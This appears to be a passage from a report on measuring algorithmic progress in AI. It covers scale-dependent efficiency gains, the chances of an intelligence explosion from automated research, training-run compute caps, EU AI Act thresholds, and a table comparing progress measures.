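Ho weighs both effects in a survey for Epoch AI. Many existing estimates of r rely on the old rate of 3-fold a year, and Ho's best guess of 10-fold would raise them. But existing models explain software progress by research effort, or by effort and compute for experiments, and to Ho's knowledge none includes the contribution from larger training runs. Ho concludes that an explosion is less likely than it had seemed before the survey, though still possible. Automated researchers might find many methods that work equally well at every scale or that bring large gains at current budgets. Ho suspects that both kinds are hard to find, because human researchers would otherwise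 have found them already. Better data, such as better tasks for reinforcement learning, might also avoid the limit. Ho still sees about a 15% chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in one year once AI research is automated.

Davidson agrees about the direction of the error but thinks it is small, because companies probably compare new methods with recent ones at nearly the same scale. In Davidson's invented example, correcting the error would lower r by about a quarter with yearly comparisons and by much less with quarterly ones.

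The disagreement comes partly from using different data. Davidson's argument concerns the tenfold yearly gains that companies are rumoured to measure internally. The published estimates of r that use the threefold rate need a larger correction, because that rate covers the change from LSTMs to Transformers. The companies' figures might need only a small correction, but outsiders can't check how the companies obtained them.

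James Tillman, in Forethought's notes on scale-dependent algorithms, argues that scale dependence could make an explosion less likely, for the reason Ho gives, or more likely. He suggests it could be more likely because each scale of compute may open up new methods that did not work at smaller scales. Slow progress at 10^18 FLOP would then be weak evidence about how many methods remain to be found at the frontier. If an explosion began when training runs had reached 10^32 FLOP, there might be many methods to find that are unavailable at 10^27 FLOP.

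This argument widens the uncertainty more than it raises the estimate, since there could just as well be fewer new methods to find at larger scales. Automated researchers might also struggle to recognise methods that need scale. Tillman and Davidson discuss this problem in Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026). If a company replaces a thousand human researchers with a million AI researchers and keeps the same chips, the average compute per researcher for experiments falls a thousandfold. The AI researchers could pool their compute for a few large tests, but would then have to choose well among many more ideas.

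In the version of Whitfill and colleagues' model that includes labour, a shortage of experiments could stop the feedback. Labour accounts for about two thirds of research output and compute for one third. With compute fixed, efficiency then grows at 0.95 × 0.67, or 0.64, times the growth rate of research labour. If the labour of AI researchers only keeps pace with software efficiency, each round of improvement is smaller than the last. For an explosion, the growth rate of labour would have to be about 1.6 times that of efficiency, which might happen if AI researchers became both more numerous and more skilled.

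### Caps on training runs

Some proposals for controlling advanced AI would limit the compute used in any one training run. One proposed international agreement sets the limit at 10^24 FLOP. It notes that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, and recommends restricting algorithmic research as well. Forethought points out that if much of this progress came from scaling up, the limit would stay effective for longer than expected, and the case for restricting research would be weaker.

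Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP with today's methods. A developer who stays under the limit needs a further 100-fold gain in efficiency.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Years until a run under the limit is enough |
|---|---|
| 1.9-fold (3-fold with the effect of scale removed) | 7 |
| 3-fold | 4 |
| 16-fold (median from released models, 2023 to 2025) | 1.7 |

The 16-fold rate is a serious reason not to rely on a cap alone. It measures how fast the compute needed to reach a fixed score falls, so growth in the largest training runs can't produce it simply by enlarging the gain from an old method. However, many of the models used to calculate it probably learned from the output of larger ones. A worldwide cap would stop developers from training larger models for this purpose, although they could still use those trained before the cap. The rate under a cap would probably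 be lower, but how much lower is unknown.

Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that export controls on chips probably won't do so in rival countries either. If past trends continue, the typical innovation that uses significant compute would take 10^24 FLOP to develop by 2028, so a cap at that level might begin to slow research then.

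The opposite policy would let training runs grow while slowing algorithmic research. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* plan, for example, training runs grow from 10^26 FLOP to 10^32 by 2035. Forethought doubts that this would stop researchers from finding new methods, because larger runs make the methods' advantages more obvious. If an untried method had a gain of 2 at 10^26 FLOP, and the gain grew with compute as quickly as the Transformer's did, it would be almost 200 at 10^32 FLOP. Researchers could notice a gain that large even if they implemented the method carelessly and had little skill at choosing experiments.

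Regulators also use compute thresholds to decide which models need scrutiny. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and lets the European Commission change the threshold as algorithms improve. Heim and Koessler see a dilemma in lowering it. Better algorithms make smaller training runs more capable, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But they also let more small developers train capable models, and a lower threshold would subject these developers to rules that are costly to follow and enforce. Safety measures may improve too, so algorithmic progress sets only an upper limit on how quickly the threshold should fall.

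If the Commission lowered the threshold by a constant factor of 3 each year, it would reach 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP after three years. With a factor of 1.9, it would reach about 1.5 × 10^24, about four times as high. The choice of rate could decide whether a university or a small company has to comply.

A threshold in effective compute would adjust automatically for better methods, but Heim and Koessler warn that the result would depend on the reference model. When gains depend on scale, the choice of reference also changes how fast a model approaches the threshold. A Transformer trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP would exceed a threshold of 10^25 if the reference were the LSTM, but would be far below it if the reference were an identical Transformer. No regulator would choose the LSTM today, but any reference method becomes outdated, and the gap between it and new models grows with every increase in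 compute.

### Where each measure predicts well

| Measure | What it needs | Where it predicts well | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute equivalent gain at a constant yearly rate | One rate of progress and a forecast of compute | Frontier models while compute grows at its past rate | Slowing or frozen compute; a change of reference method |
| CEG function | Runs with the old and new methods at several scales | Known methods at different budgets, including after a slowdown | Budgets far beyond the test runs; methods not yet invented |
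| Gain at a fixed training budget | New methods retrained on an old budget | Frozen budgets and caps on training runs | Growing budgets, because it undervalues methods that need scale |
| Fall in compute at a fixed score, from released models | Public scores and estimates of training compute | When other developers will match an existing capability | New capabilities; a world with no larger models to learn from |
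| Data efficiency | Runs that vary the text or its amount | Progress when text is scarcer than compute | Budgets or tests unlike those in the experiments |
| Price at a constant score | Prices and the number of tokens per task | When an existing capability will become affordable | The first arrival of a capability |
| Capability index | Scores for many models on many benchmarks | The frontier over the next year or two, if inputs keep growing as before | A change in the growth of compute; skills that benchmarks don't cover |
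| Time horizon | Tasks timed with skilled people | Software tasks with checkable answers, if the trend continues | A change in the growth of compute; work that is hard to grade |
| Coding uplift | Trials with engineers or surveys of them | When AI can take over coding in the near future | Biased self-reports; a change in the growth of compute |
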